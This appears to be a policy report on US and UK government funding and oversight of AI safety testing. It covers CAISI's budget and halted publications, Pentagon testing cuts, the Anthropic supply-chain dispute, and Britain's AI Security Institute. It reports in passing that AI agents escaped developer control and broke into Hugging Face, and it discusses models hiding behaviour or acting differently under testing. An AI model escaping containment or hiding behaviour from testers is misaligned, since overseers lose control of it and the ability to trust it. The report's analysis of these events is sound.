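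About $11 million of the increase would pay for rapid tests of what American and foreign systems can do, where they are vulnerable, and whether they threaten national security. The new staff would include five AI evaluation scientists and two senior specialists in cyber offence. The other $5 million would pay for research and published evaluations to promote AI that "protects free speech and American values". The whole increase fits the narrow count of safety spending if that count covers any research on how models behave. If testing for American values is not considered safety work, only the $11 million fits.

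The request stands out because the administration wanted to cut most of what NIST does. NIST's own figures, in millions of dollars, are:

| NIST programme | 2026 enacted | 2027 request | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 56.0 | 73.0 | +30% |
| Cybersecurity and privacy | 88.0 | 85.0 | −3% |
| Quantum science | 90.0 | 62.0 | −31% |
| Biotechnology | 57.4 | 38.0 | −34% |
| All laboratory programmes | 843.9 | 729.2 | −14% |

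The laboratory total leaves out local projects that individual members of Congress added. AI was the only research programme for which the administration requested an increase. The cut to cybersecurity work, part of which belongs in the middle count, would offset about $3 million of the AI increase.

NIST starts from an "existing base" of $11 million for the centre, although Congress allowed up to $10 million, and it does not explain the difference. NIST's figure for all its AI work in 2026, $56.0 million, is also $1 million higher than the figure from Congress, so it may have added $1 million to the AI programme and given it to the centre on top of the $10 million for expansion. The difference could also be due to inflation, because NIST added $0.947 million to the AI programme for rising costs before it worked out the increase, and $10.947 million rounds to $11 million.

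There are also two figures for the total request. The budget submission gives $27 million, the sum of $11 million and a $16 million increase. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a set of June slides by two NIST officials, shows the centre's budget rising from $11.0 million to $28.0 million. According to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing for a July hearing, AI work at NIST would grow by $17.0 million, of which $16.053 million is for expanding the centre and $0.947 million is the adjustment to the base. The slides seem to add the whole $17.0 million to the centre's budget, so $27 million is the better figure.

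Congress has not yet decided on the administration's request. The House bill would give NIST's laboratories $725 million, slightly less than the administration wanted and $119 million below the previous year, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats. In November 2026 the Senate Appropriations Committee proposed $1.1 billion for NIST as a whole. Its summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists AI among several fields the money should support. Neither that summary nor NIST's slides on the House bill give a separate sum for the centre.

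The two chambers have not yet agreed, so the government is running on a stopgap law that expires on 11 December, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. Stopgap laws usually continue the previous year's funding. An Associated Press report of 8 November, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), still put the centre's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

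Money from Congress can also go unspent for a while. In fiscal 2025, NIST had $51.0 million for AI work and committed only $38.2 million. It planned to commit $70.0 million in fiscal 2026, more than that year's new money, so it must have meant to use some of what was left over. Annual appropriations are therefore a rough guide to how much testing took place in any one year.

### The halt to public reports

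The centre used to publish some of its findings. In September 2025 it reported security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and on 1 May 2026 it published an evaluation of the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro. In the April budget request, publication is a measure of success. NIST expected eight published reports on advanced models in 2027 with the extra money and four without it. With the money, it expected the number to rise to twelve a year by 2029.

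In April the White House removed the centre's director, Collin Burns, four days after he took over. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, where Burns had worked. In May the Commerce Department removed the details of its agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI from its website without giving a reason.

In May, Trump postponed an executive order on testing new AI models hours before officials expected to announce it. CyberScoop reported that the draft would have given the NSA, the Treasury and other agencies 90 days to test each new model. In the order he signed on 2 June, Trump asked companies to provide access voluntarily, up to 30 days before wider release. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a House Republican Policy Committee summary, describes the order's aims as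 promoting innovation, strengthening cyber defences and protecting American technology from foreign adversaries.

The June order also set up a secret testing process. Budd (2026), a letter from the Republican senator Ted Budd to two White House officials, describes it. The order gave the work to three officials outside the Commerce Department: the treasury secretary, the director of the NSA and the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps to defend civilian networks. They were to create classified benchmarks of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations, and to decide how capable a model had to be to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA director could decide when to share the results with developers and researchers.

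A week after Trump signed the order, Amrith Ramkumar reported in *The Wall Street Journal* that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model reviews while they put the order into effect. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Ramkumar's report, summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, relied on unnamed sources. They linked the halt to growing concern that people could use models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI could still test models and share its findings inside the government. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

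The White House has said very little in public about why the reports were stopped. Its spokeswoman Liz Huston told the *Journal* that Trump's AI agenda was a "whole-of-government effort" to which many agencies contributed, but she gave no reason for stopping them in that statement. The national security explanation comes from the *Journal*'s anonymous sources. It is plausible because a report ranking models by how well they break into computers could help an attacker choose one.

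A government that wants to beat China has a reason to publish the flaws in Chinese AI, as Budd's objection illustrates. He shares the administration's view of AI as a contest with China, and had chaired the Senate Commerce Committee's hearing on the Action Plan, *AI've Got a Plan* (2025). In his letter he praised the NSA's expertise and agreed that foreign theft of technology was a danger. But he argued that CAISI's public reports on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models, and he asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible".

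The halt continued after the reason given for it no longer applied. In August, officials finished the voluntary testing framework under the June order but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. That month, Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that the White House was working with companies on secret safety measures, and that lawmakers had attacked its approach as "ad-hoc". The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for documents about the framework and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The administration then declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

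By November the centre was still not publishing. According to ABC News, Burns's replacement had resigned after a few months and the head of NIST was also serving as acting director. Two former officials, who remained anonymous because they feared reprisals against current staff, told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics worried that the White House might soften or suppress findings that embarrassed the industry. Others thought being closer to Trump could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money.

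The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre. It said instead that Trump had set up a Super Intelligence Force, had asked his science advisers for a report on AI risks, and would ensure continued American leadership.

### The accord and the bills

Trump's main response to the summer's incidents, in which AI agents escaped their developers' control, was a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Companies signed it on 29 September 2026, and Trump asked them for "tremendous self-policing". Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

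Companies must hire auditors a month before the standards are due. This order is odd but may not matter much, since the auditors could spend that month learning how each company works. Who gets to read their findings and what happens to a company that fails matter more. In November, ABC News noted that the administration had not said how it would monitor the agreement. The companies' spending on auditors is private, so none of the three counts includes it.

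Members of Congress from both parties have tried to give the centre a permanent basis in law, which would make it harder for a president to close or redirect it. In February 2026 two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced a bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 3952* (2026), that would establish the centre within NIST and have it develop testing standards and tools. Most of this would be voluntary, according to congress.wiki's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), an unofficial summary.

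A House bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has gone further. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously on 25 June, about two weeks after news of the publication halt, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would rename the centre again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, though Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate law.

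Obernolte said $20 million, double the centre's current allocation, was "insufficient" for everything his own bill would ask the centre to do. He proposed $100 million a year, then withdrew the proposal, saying nobody could yet know the right amount. The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Babin, also favoured more than $20 million, but did not want the funding level to endanger the bill. The main dispute was therefore over how much to increase the centre's funding.

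Obernolte has also worked with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, on a wider draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). Its first title covers the governance of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. According to Roll Call, the draft would combine a legal basis for the centre and safety provisions for these models with a ban on many state AI laws. Members who want only federal testing, or only the ban on state laws, might have to accept both, which makes it hard to read a single view of AI into the final text.

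After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted another bill, the FRONTIER Act, to address containment. Containment means keeping a model inside the systems its developers have set aside for it. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported in August that he was also pressing for a committee session on the bill in September.

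### How far framing explains the changes

Framing explains little about the centre's funding. Congress allowed it up to $10 million both when it was a safety institute under Biden and when it was a standards centre under Trump. Congress also resisted cuts to the rest of NIST. Trump's 2026 budget would have cut NIST's laboratory funding to $707.2 million, according to Gates and Szakal, but Congress provided $843.9 million.

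The 2027 request is more informative, because it shows what the administration wanted before Congress bargained over it. The administration talks of dominance and wanted to cut most of NIST, yet it asked for more than twice the centre's current budget, with most of the increase going to testing. This is modest evidence against the strongest version of the argument that rivalry weakens safety work, since $27 million is very little for the federal government and Congress may not provide it. The summer's incidents cannot explain the request, because NIST submitted it in April.

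NIST's officials may have chosen the language of the request to win the money. In April 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and more than twenty other organisations wrote to the House Appropriations Committee asking for more funding for NIST and CAISI. The signatories included groups that mainly work on AI safety, such as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and FAR.AI. They mentioned protecting the public from harm, but based most of their case on American competitiveness and Trump's Action Plan. NIST's officials may well use the language of competition for the same reason these safety groups did.

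By contrast, a change in framing does fit the timing of the halt in publication. A change of president cannot explain it, because Trump was in office both in April, when NIST planned eight public reports for 2027, and in June, when officials stopped them. The incidents of July and later came too late to cause the halt, although they may have helped prolong it. By June, Anthropic's Mythos had made officials more worried about cyberattacks, and Trump had given security agencies a leading role in testing. Once officials thought of test results as information about weapons, it was normal to keep them secret.

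The effect of the framing is harder to separate from the effect of the agencies. The *Journal* described the June order as a win for Cairncross and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and some officials thought the new process duplicated CAISI's work. Cairncross then helped to silence the office that his allies had displaced. He would have had reason to support the same instruction whether he believed that publication was dangerous or wanted the government's findings to go through one channel, preferably his own.

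Disorder is another possible cause. In *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute critical of the administration, blames weakened agencies, contradictory impulses on regulation and openness to outside interests. The quick removal of Burns and the postponed order support this view, and a centre without a permanent head is badly placed to argue for its right to publish. But disorder explains the following months poorly. The pause was meant to last only while officials carried out the June order, so it should have ended when they finished the testing framework in August. They also kept the framework secret and refused to release documents about it after a lawsuit.

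The breadth of the halt also suggests a motive beyond caution. If the only aim had been to keep dangerous details from attackers, the government could have removed those details from each report or held back reports on the most capable models. It would have had little reason to stop CAISI from warning American companies about weaknesses in DeepSeek's models, which anyone can download and test.

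## United States: the defence department

The civilian testing centre's $10 million is tiny compared with the budget of the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration has called the Department of War since September 2025. The department treats AI mainly as a way to win wars. If security institutions pay for safety work because they need dependable weapons, there should be evidence of it in this department.

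### Four documents on speed and reliability

The department wrote its first AI strategy in 2018 and published a summary in February 2019. In the summary, officials warned that failing to adopt AI would leave the country with "legacy systems irrelevant to the defense of our people". They also made leadership in military ethics and AI safety one of five areas of work, and promised research on AI that was "resilient, robust, reliable, and secure".

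In February 2020 the department adopted five ethical principles: its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. A reliable system must have "explicit, well-defined uses", and the department must test it for those uses throughout its life. A governable system must let people switch it off if it behaves in ways they did not intend.

The 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons, which replaced one from 2012, covers weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action. It requires designs that let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and testing in realistic conditions. Senior officials review many of these weapons before development and again before use, but the deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, a fact that became important in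 the 2026 dispute with Anthropic.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth took a different approach in the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January. He called AI adoption "a race", said the armed forces must become "AI-first", and ordered officials to find and remove bureaucratic barriers. "Speed wins", he wrote (quoted in Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*). He told commanders to accept that the risks of moving too slowly outweighed the risks of "imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment means how closely a model's behaviour matches what people intend.

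Hegseth's department issued the strategy and two other memos that day, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's guide for contractors. In a speech about the new approach, Hegseth gave his chief AI office 30 days to define measures of how quickly the department deploys AI, with reports at least monthly after that. He also promised a "wartime approach to people and policies that block this progress", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

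Officials already feared falling behind in 2018. In the first three documents, they presented testing and review as part of what made AI militarily useful, but in 2026 Hegseth treated many internal checks as obstacles. The party in power does not explain the difference, because Trump was also president when the department wrote the 2018 strategy and the 2020 principles. A new secretary and much more capable AI are both plausible explanations.

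### Money for autonomy and money for testing

The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, published in November 2026, recommends $1,072.7 billion for the department in fiscal 2027. The committee complains that the military buys innovative technology too slowly. It recommends $92 billion more than the administration's discretionary request, for areas including munitions, shipbuilding, drones and defences against drones. The committee does not list AI or testing among these areas, but it does not present the list as complete.

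The clearest figure for autonomous systems comes from the fiscal 2026 budget request, the first in which the department gave autonomy its own heading. The department asked for $13.4 billion, including $9.4 billion for aerial drones and about $200 million for AI and automation technology itself. The total does not show how much would go to testing, because a weapon's programme office normally pays for many of its tests from the weapon's development budget. Calculating the ratio of all AI testing to all AI purchases would require separating testing costs from development costs in each programme.

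In May 2025 Hegseth ordered cuts to the office that independently checks the armed forces' weapons tests, and projected savings of $300 million a year. USNI News described this as an 80% cut to the office's budget. If both figures refer to the same budget, it would have fallen from about $375 million to $75 million, or from 2.8% of the autonomy request to 0.6%. These percentages overstate the oversight of AI, since the office also checks ships, missiles and other systems. The projected savings equal about 0.03% of the Senate committee's total for 2027, so a shortage of money is unlikely to explain the cut.

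The department also pays for research on how AI fails, much of it through the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk technology projects. Several of its programmes address problems that civilian safety researchers study too:

- *GARD* developed defences against inputs that an enemy designs to fool an AI system, such as a pattern that makes a vehicle look like something else.
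- *AI Quantified* looks for mathematical ways to guarantee what a model can and cannot do, so that testers do not have to rely only on examples.
- *SABER* is building a team to attack AI-enabled battlefield systems and find their weaknesses before an enemy does.
- *ASIMOV* develops benchmarks for how ethically difficult a military task is and whether an autonomous system is ready for it.

AI Quantified belongs in the narrow count of safety spending, because a method for predicting a model's failures would be as useful to a hospital as to an army. SABER belongs in the broad count. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge belongs in the middle count, because it awarded $29.5 million in prizes to teams whose AI systems found and repaired flaws in widely used software. DARPA's spending therefore gives some support to the idea that military money can pay for safety research with civilian value.

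### The cut to the testing office

The Army, Navy and Air Force test their own weapons, which gives them a reason to be lenient. Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to provide a second opinion. Operational testing means trying a weapon in realistic conditions with the kind of troops who will use it. The office approves plans for these tests, observes them, and reports the results to the defence secretary and Congress.

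In a memo of 27 May 2025, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), Hegseth said that a review had found "redundant, nonessential, nonstatutory functions" in the office, which he blamed for slowing the delivery of weapons. The office had 94 employees, 82 civilians and 12 in uniform, according to The Washington Times (2025). Hegseth told it to keep 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader. He also put its senior civilian leaders on leave at once and ended its contractor support within seven days.

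Figures for the cut vary because some sources count people and others count posts. A letter from Senator Warren's office (2026) cites findings by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30. The oversight list also shrank, from 265 weapons programmes to 173, so the number of programmes per authorised civilian post rose from about two to almost six. Staffing recovered to 45 positions by September 2025, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

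Former officials disagreed about how much harm the cut would do. Some said in Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025) that the office's second opinions might get worse but safety might not suffer, which is plausible because the armed forces still carry out the tests. Others warned in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* that weapons might reach troops sooner but without independent scrutiny.

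The later evidence favours the critics. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that the remaining staff took on more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. Staff said this made weapons more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortcomings. Stopping work on a support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months. But most of this evidence comes from people whose office had lost much of its staff, and GAO did not identify a weapon that failed because of the cuts.

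Staff interviewed by GAO were particularly concerned about fast-moving technology. They feared that the armed forces could avoid some operational testing by using the middle tier of acquisition, a shortcut for buying some weapons that the department wants to build or field within a few years. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether to require oversight of these programmes and of classified ones.

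Testing can be faster without being weaker. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), defence organisations saw modern methods, such as digital engineering tools, as a way to get weapons to troops sooner. But their plans also called for highly skilled staff, and the 2025 cuts removed some of the people who knew most about particular types of weapon.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. It would be the twelfth combatant command, according to Peniston (2026), in *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*. A combatant command directs forces from several services, either in one part of the world or for one kind of task. The new command, led by a four-star officer, would spread drones, robots and AI across the armed forces in what Hegseth called "the fastest peacetime shift in modern military history".

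*Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reported in October that each service would also set up its own component. The department aims to establish the command by 1 October 2027 but needs approval from Congress, according to *Pentagon Announces Plan To Launch 'Autonomous Warfare Command'* (Weeks, 2026). Project Agincourt, the team preparing the command, set near-term deadlines in an internal memo two months after the announcement, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

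Hegseth said the command would have its own staff, budget and power to buy equipment. That could improve reliability, since officers who must fight with a drone have a strong reason to reject one that doesn't work. But Bot Mutiny's *Hegseth's Pentagon plans Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) cites a report by The Intercept, an investigative news site, that the purchasing powers would thwart effective oversight. Former defence officials told The Intercept that the plans invited waste and fraud. These are predictions about a command that does not exist yet, and Congress could still require testing as a condition of approving it.

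### The dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In July 2025 the defence department awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic let military users do many things it forbade other customers to do, including offensive cyber operations, but its terms prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California details how this arrangement collapsed.

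In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, he argued that AI made new kinds of monitoring possible that existing law did not address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

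The department held that elected leaders and the military, not a supplier, should decide how to fight within the law. Hegseth's January strategy ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. In a meeting on 24 February 2026, he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said no company could hold a veto over the department. If Anthropic did not agree by 27 February, he said, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label that Congress designed to keep saboteurs out of sensitive systems. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without the limits.

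The two threats contradict each other, because one implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the other implies that it is essential. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, though some had six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the supply-chain label and told military contractors to stop doing any business with the company.

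Under Secretary Emil Michael gave the department's reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, that the model could contain hidden biases, and that its behaviour could drift. He also said the company wanted a role in approving operations. He later said that Anthropic had offered exceptions to its limits, but only if the department called to ask for them in real time. Commanders could reasonably object to having to do this during an attack.

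In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism, denied it a fair process, and misused the supply-chain law. Deployed Claude models do not change on their own, and Anthropic cannot see, alter or shut them down. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin noted that Michael had told Amodei "we are very close here" about a contract the day after the formal label. She also noted that other agencies were still discussing work with Anthropic's newer Mythos model.

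A month later, on 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate decision, made under a 2018 procurement law, to exclude Claude from the department's supply chain. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it doing authorised work, Huamani reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). Neomi Rao joined him and Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The majority found "ample support" for the department's view of the risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

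The rulings concern different laws, so both can stand, but their accounts of the danger are harder to reconcile. Lin found that Anthropic cannot interfere with a deployed model, which addresses Michael's fear that it might do so during a battle. The finding does not fully resolve Katsas's concern, because a company could build unwanted behaviour into its next model before handing it over. The department lowers that risk by testing each new model before approving it, but a test can miss something a developer has deliberately hidden. Lin also found no articulable basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model.

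For now the department can keep Claude out of its systems and off defence contracts. By September it was preparing to move all its classified AI work to other suppliers by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicts that the court will probably agree to the rehearing, based on its record since 2018.

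### Dependable weapons and well-behaved models

Armed forces pay to find out whether AI works. Before the department approves a new Claude model, it and outside cloud providers give the model prompts that resemble real tasks and compare its answers with set baselines and with people's answers. They also test its security. A commander who relies on a model to sort intelligence reports needs to know how often it is wrong, and that need is enough to justify funding the test without appealing to the public good.

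This is reliability in use, meaning whether a system does what its operator wants in the setting the military bought it for. Model behaviour is broader and includes how a model acts in untested situations, whether it pursues goals its users never gave it, and whether it behaves differently when it can tell that someone is testing it. An army has some reason to care about all of these, but a programme office with a delivery date will usually test only the tasks in its contract.

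Anthropic had different reasons for its two limits. Its limit on lethal autonomous warfare was largely about reliability, so better models and better tests could in principle resolve the concern. Its limit on mass surveillance was mainly about what a government should be able to do to its citizens. Military testing could never remove that objection, because a more dependable model would make the surveillance more effective.

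The department itself raised concerns about model behaviour when it wanted to exclude Anthropic. Michael's memo mentioned hidden biases and drift. At a hearing in May, Katsas called the model "unpredictable" and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But every large AI model has this problem, so switching suppliers does not solve it. If unpredictability was the main worry, the department had reason to test all its suppliers more strictly. Anthropic differed from the others in "trust", as Lin put it, and the quarrel was over who could set limits on use.

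The need for dependable weapons therefore supports some safety spending, mostly in the broad count, though DARPA adds a little to the narrow one. It did not stop Secretary Hegseth, who wanted to move faster, from cutting independent oversight. The January 2026 strategy cannot have caused that cut, which came more than seven months earlier and applied to all weapons. More likely, both reflect Hegseth's view that internal checks slow the armed forces down. His priorities may matter more here than the military framing of AI, since the department's leaders also saw AI as a military asset in 2018 and 2020, when they promised more testing.

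Outsiders can follow only part of this. The testing office publishes an annual report on weapons programmes, but since the 2021 edition it has kept some findings in a restricted version. GAO's 2026 report describes how the cuts affected the office's work but not how particular AI systems performed. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that The Intercept had to sue to obtain contract records of the military's work with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The description of how the department tests Claude also became public through litigation, because Anthropic submitted it as evidence when it sued.

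## United Kingdom: from Safety Institute to Security Institute

In February 2025, Britain replaced "safety" with "security" in the name of its AI testing institute. The United States also dropped "safety" when it first renamed CAISI about four months later. Over the next two years, British ministers promised their institute far more money.

### From taskforce to institute

The institute grew out of a project with partly industrial aims. In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government promised £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. The government wanted the taskforce to build British capabilities and encourage adoption, as well as make the technology safe. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became chair in June and hired researchers to study how the models behaved. Ministers renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September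 and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November, at the time of the Bletchley Park summit.

Sunak's government wanted the institute to explore all the risks of AI, from social harms such as bias and misinformation to the loss of human control. The 2025 remit was formally a "significant departure" from that goal, as eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* puts it, but most of what ministers later called security work had already begun under the old name. The institute's first published test results, in May 2024, covered cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, models acting as agents, and how easily users could get round safeguards.

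### What the new name changed

Peter Kyle, then Labour's technology secretary, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, three days after Britain refused to sign the Paris AI summit's statement. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would concentrate on how people could use AI to make chemical and biological weapons, attack computer systems, commit fraud or produce child sexual abuse images, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle added a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office, and a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory.

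He also said that the institute's work "won't change". In a written statement to Parliament ten days later, *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) said that the new name better reflected priorities the team had always had, and Hogarth agreed. The 2024 test results support this account. But removing a subject from the remit matters even when little work on it is under way, because it gives officials a reason never to start.

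Kyle said that other teams in his department would handle bias, through work on AI assurance and the Fairness Innovation Challenge. Andy Burnham's new government broke up the department in July 2026. Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* reports where the institute, research funding and the government's digital service were moved, but does not mention the work on bias.

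The institute's remit still included loss of control. Kyle told Parliament that danger might come from the models themselves, as well as from people who misuse them, and that the institute would be critical to understanding this. In a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) gave two reasons for the new name: the AI capabilities most relevant to national security had clearly increased over the previous 18 months, and the public expected such an institute to work on serious risks. He also told the institute to test models "wherever they come from, open or closed".

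This is protective security framing, since Kyle described AI mainly as a source of danger to the public. He took a different approach to the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, proposing in July 2025 that it shift its focus to national security, defence and sovereign capability, according to Lloyd (2025), in *Alan Turing Institute*. Sixteen months earlier, ministers had promised the institute an extra £50 million over five years for health and the environment as well as defence, according to the UK government's *Spring Budget puts UK on fast-track to becoming science and technology superpower*. The case that security language is narrowing publicly funded AI research is stronger at the Turing than at the AI Security Institute.

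### Did the agenda narrow?

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the industry, was an early critic. The new link with the defence laboratory suggested to her that the government was turning its attention to military uses of advanced AI. In *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, Khlaaf (2025) welcomed the prospect of research into the risks of such uses. But she warned that "under the banner of security" the institute might scrutinise systems only superficially and approve them before they were ready. She wanted evaluators to be insulated from partnerships with industry.

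The institute's later work is broader than the 2025 press release implied. When asked about its remit that July, Clark (2025) said in *AI Security Institute and Alan Turing Institute* that it existed to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, and did not limit this to security. The AI Security Institute lists alignment and control among its research subjects. It also worked on a study of political persuasion, published in *Science*, in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain talked to chatbots. The methods that made the chatbots more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate, which makes this research on misinformation, one of the social harms in the 2023 remit.

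Loss of control over AI has become more prominent too. In October 2026 the government was considering measures against it as part of a cyber security bill, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The critics were right that the institute dropped bias as a research topic, but they had less reason to fear that it would study only threats from spies and criminals.

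Khlaaf's point about independence has held up better. On the day of the renaming, Kyle announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore how its Claude models could improve public services. In the same press release, the company's chief executive said it would keep working closely with the institute. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic offered up to £200 million in computing power, model credits and technical help to a new government-backed biosecurity laboratory. The laboratory will be an independent non-profit, so this help does not go to the institute. Still, ministers now have a reason not to annoy two companies whose models their officials test, though there is no sign that this has altered a test result.

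### What the institute publishes

The institute released its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025. The institute's researchers found ways round the safeguards of every system they tested, although this took much longer with some newer models. Models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks about half the time, up from roughly 10% in early 2024. The institute also gives away Inspect, its model-testing software, which other testers now use.

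The institute has become somewhat more willing to name the models it tests. Its May 2024 results identified five models only by colours, such as "Red" and "Purple". By November it was publishing tests of a named Claude model, so the change began before the renaming, and it has continued since. In 2026 the institute reported that two Chinese models anyone can download, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. American officials told CAISI to stop publishing this kind of comparison.

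It is harder to measure what the institute withholds. Its old parent department said in its last annual report that the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models (DSIT, 2026), but that total does not show how many tests led to a public result. The institute depends on agreements with developers for early access and works closely with the intelligence agencies, so it has both commercial and security reasons to keep details private. Kyle told Parliament that it would share its research with allies, which is a narrower promise than publishing it. But there is no evidence that it has published less since the renaming.

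The government has been slower to arrange for information to reach the institute. In March 2026 an MP asked how the institute received systematic information about AI incidents in critical infrastructure, and Narayan (2026) replied for the government in *Artificial Intelligence*. In October officials were still working out how organisations could identify and report near misses.

### A growth plan and a defence plan

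A month before the renaming, the government had adopted a strategy with a very different emphasis. The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* presents AI as a way to reach the highest sustained growth in the G7, and safety as one of Britain's advantages. The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan government response* (2025) lists leadership on safety through the institute among the "crucial prerequisites", alongside good universities, start-ups and flexible regulation. Kyle made the same argument when he renamed the institute, telling Parliament that none of the prosperity described in the plan was possible unless Britain could reduce the risks.

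The institute's funding also came from the growth plan. In the June 2025 Spending Review, which set departments' budgets for several years, the Treasury provided £2 billion for the plan. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported that £240 million of this, or 12%, was for the institute. The new Sovereign AI Unit, which backs British AI companies, was to receive up to £500 million, about twice as much.

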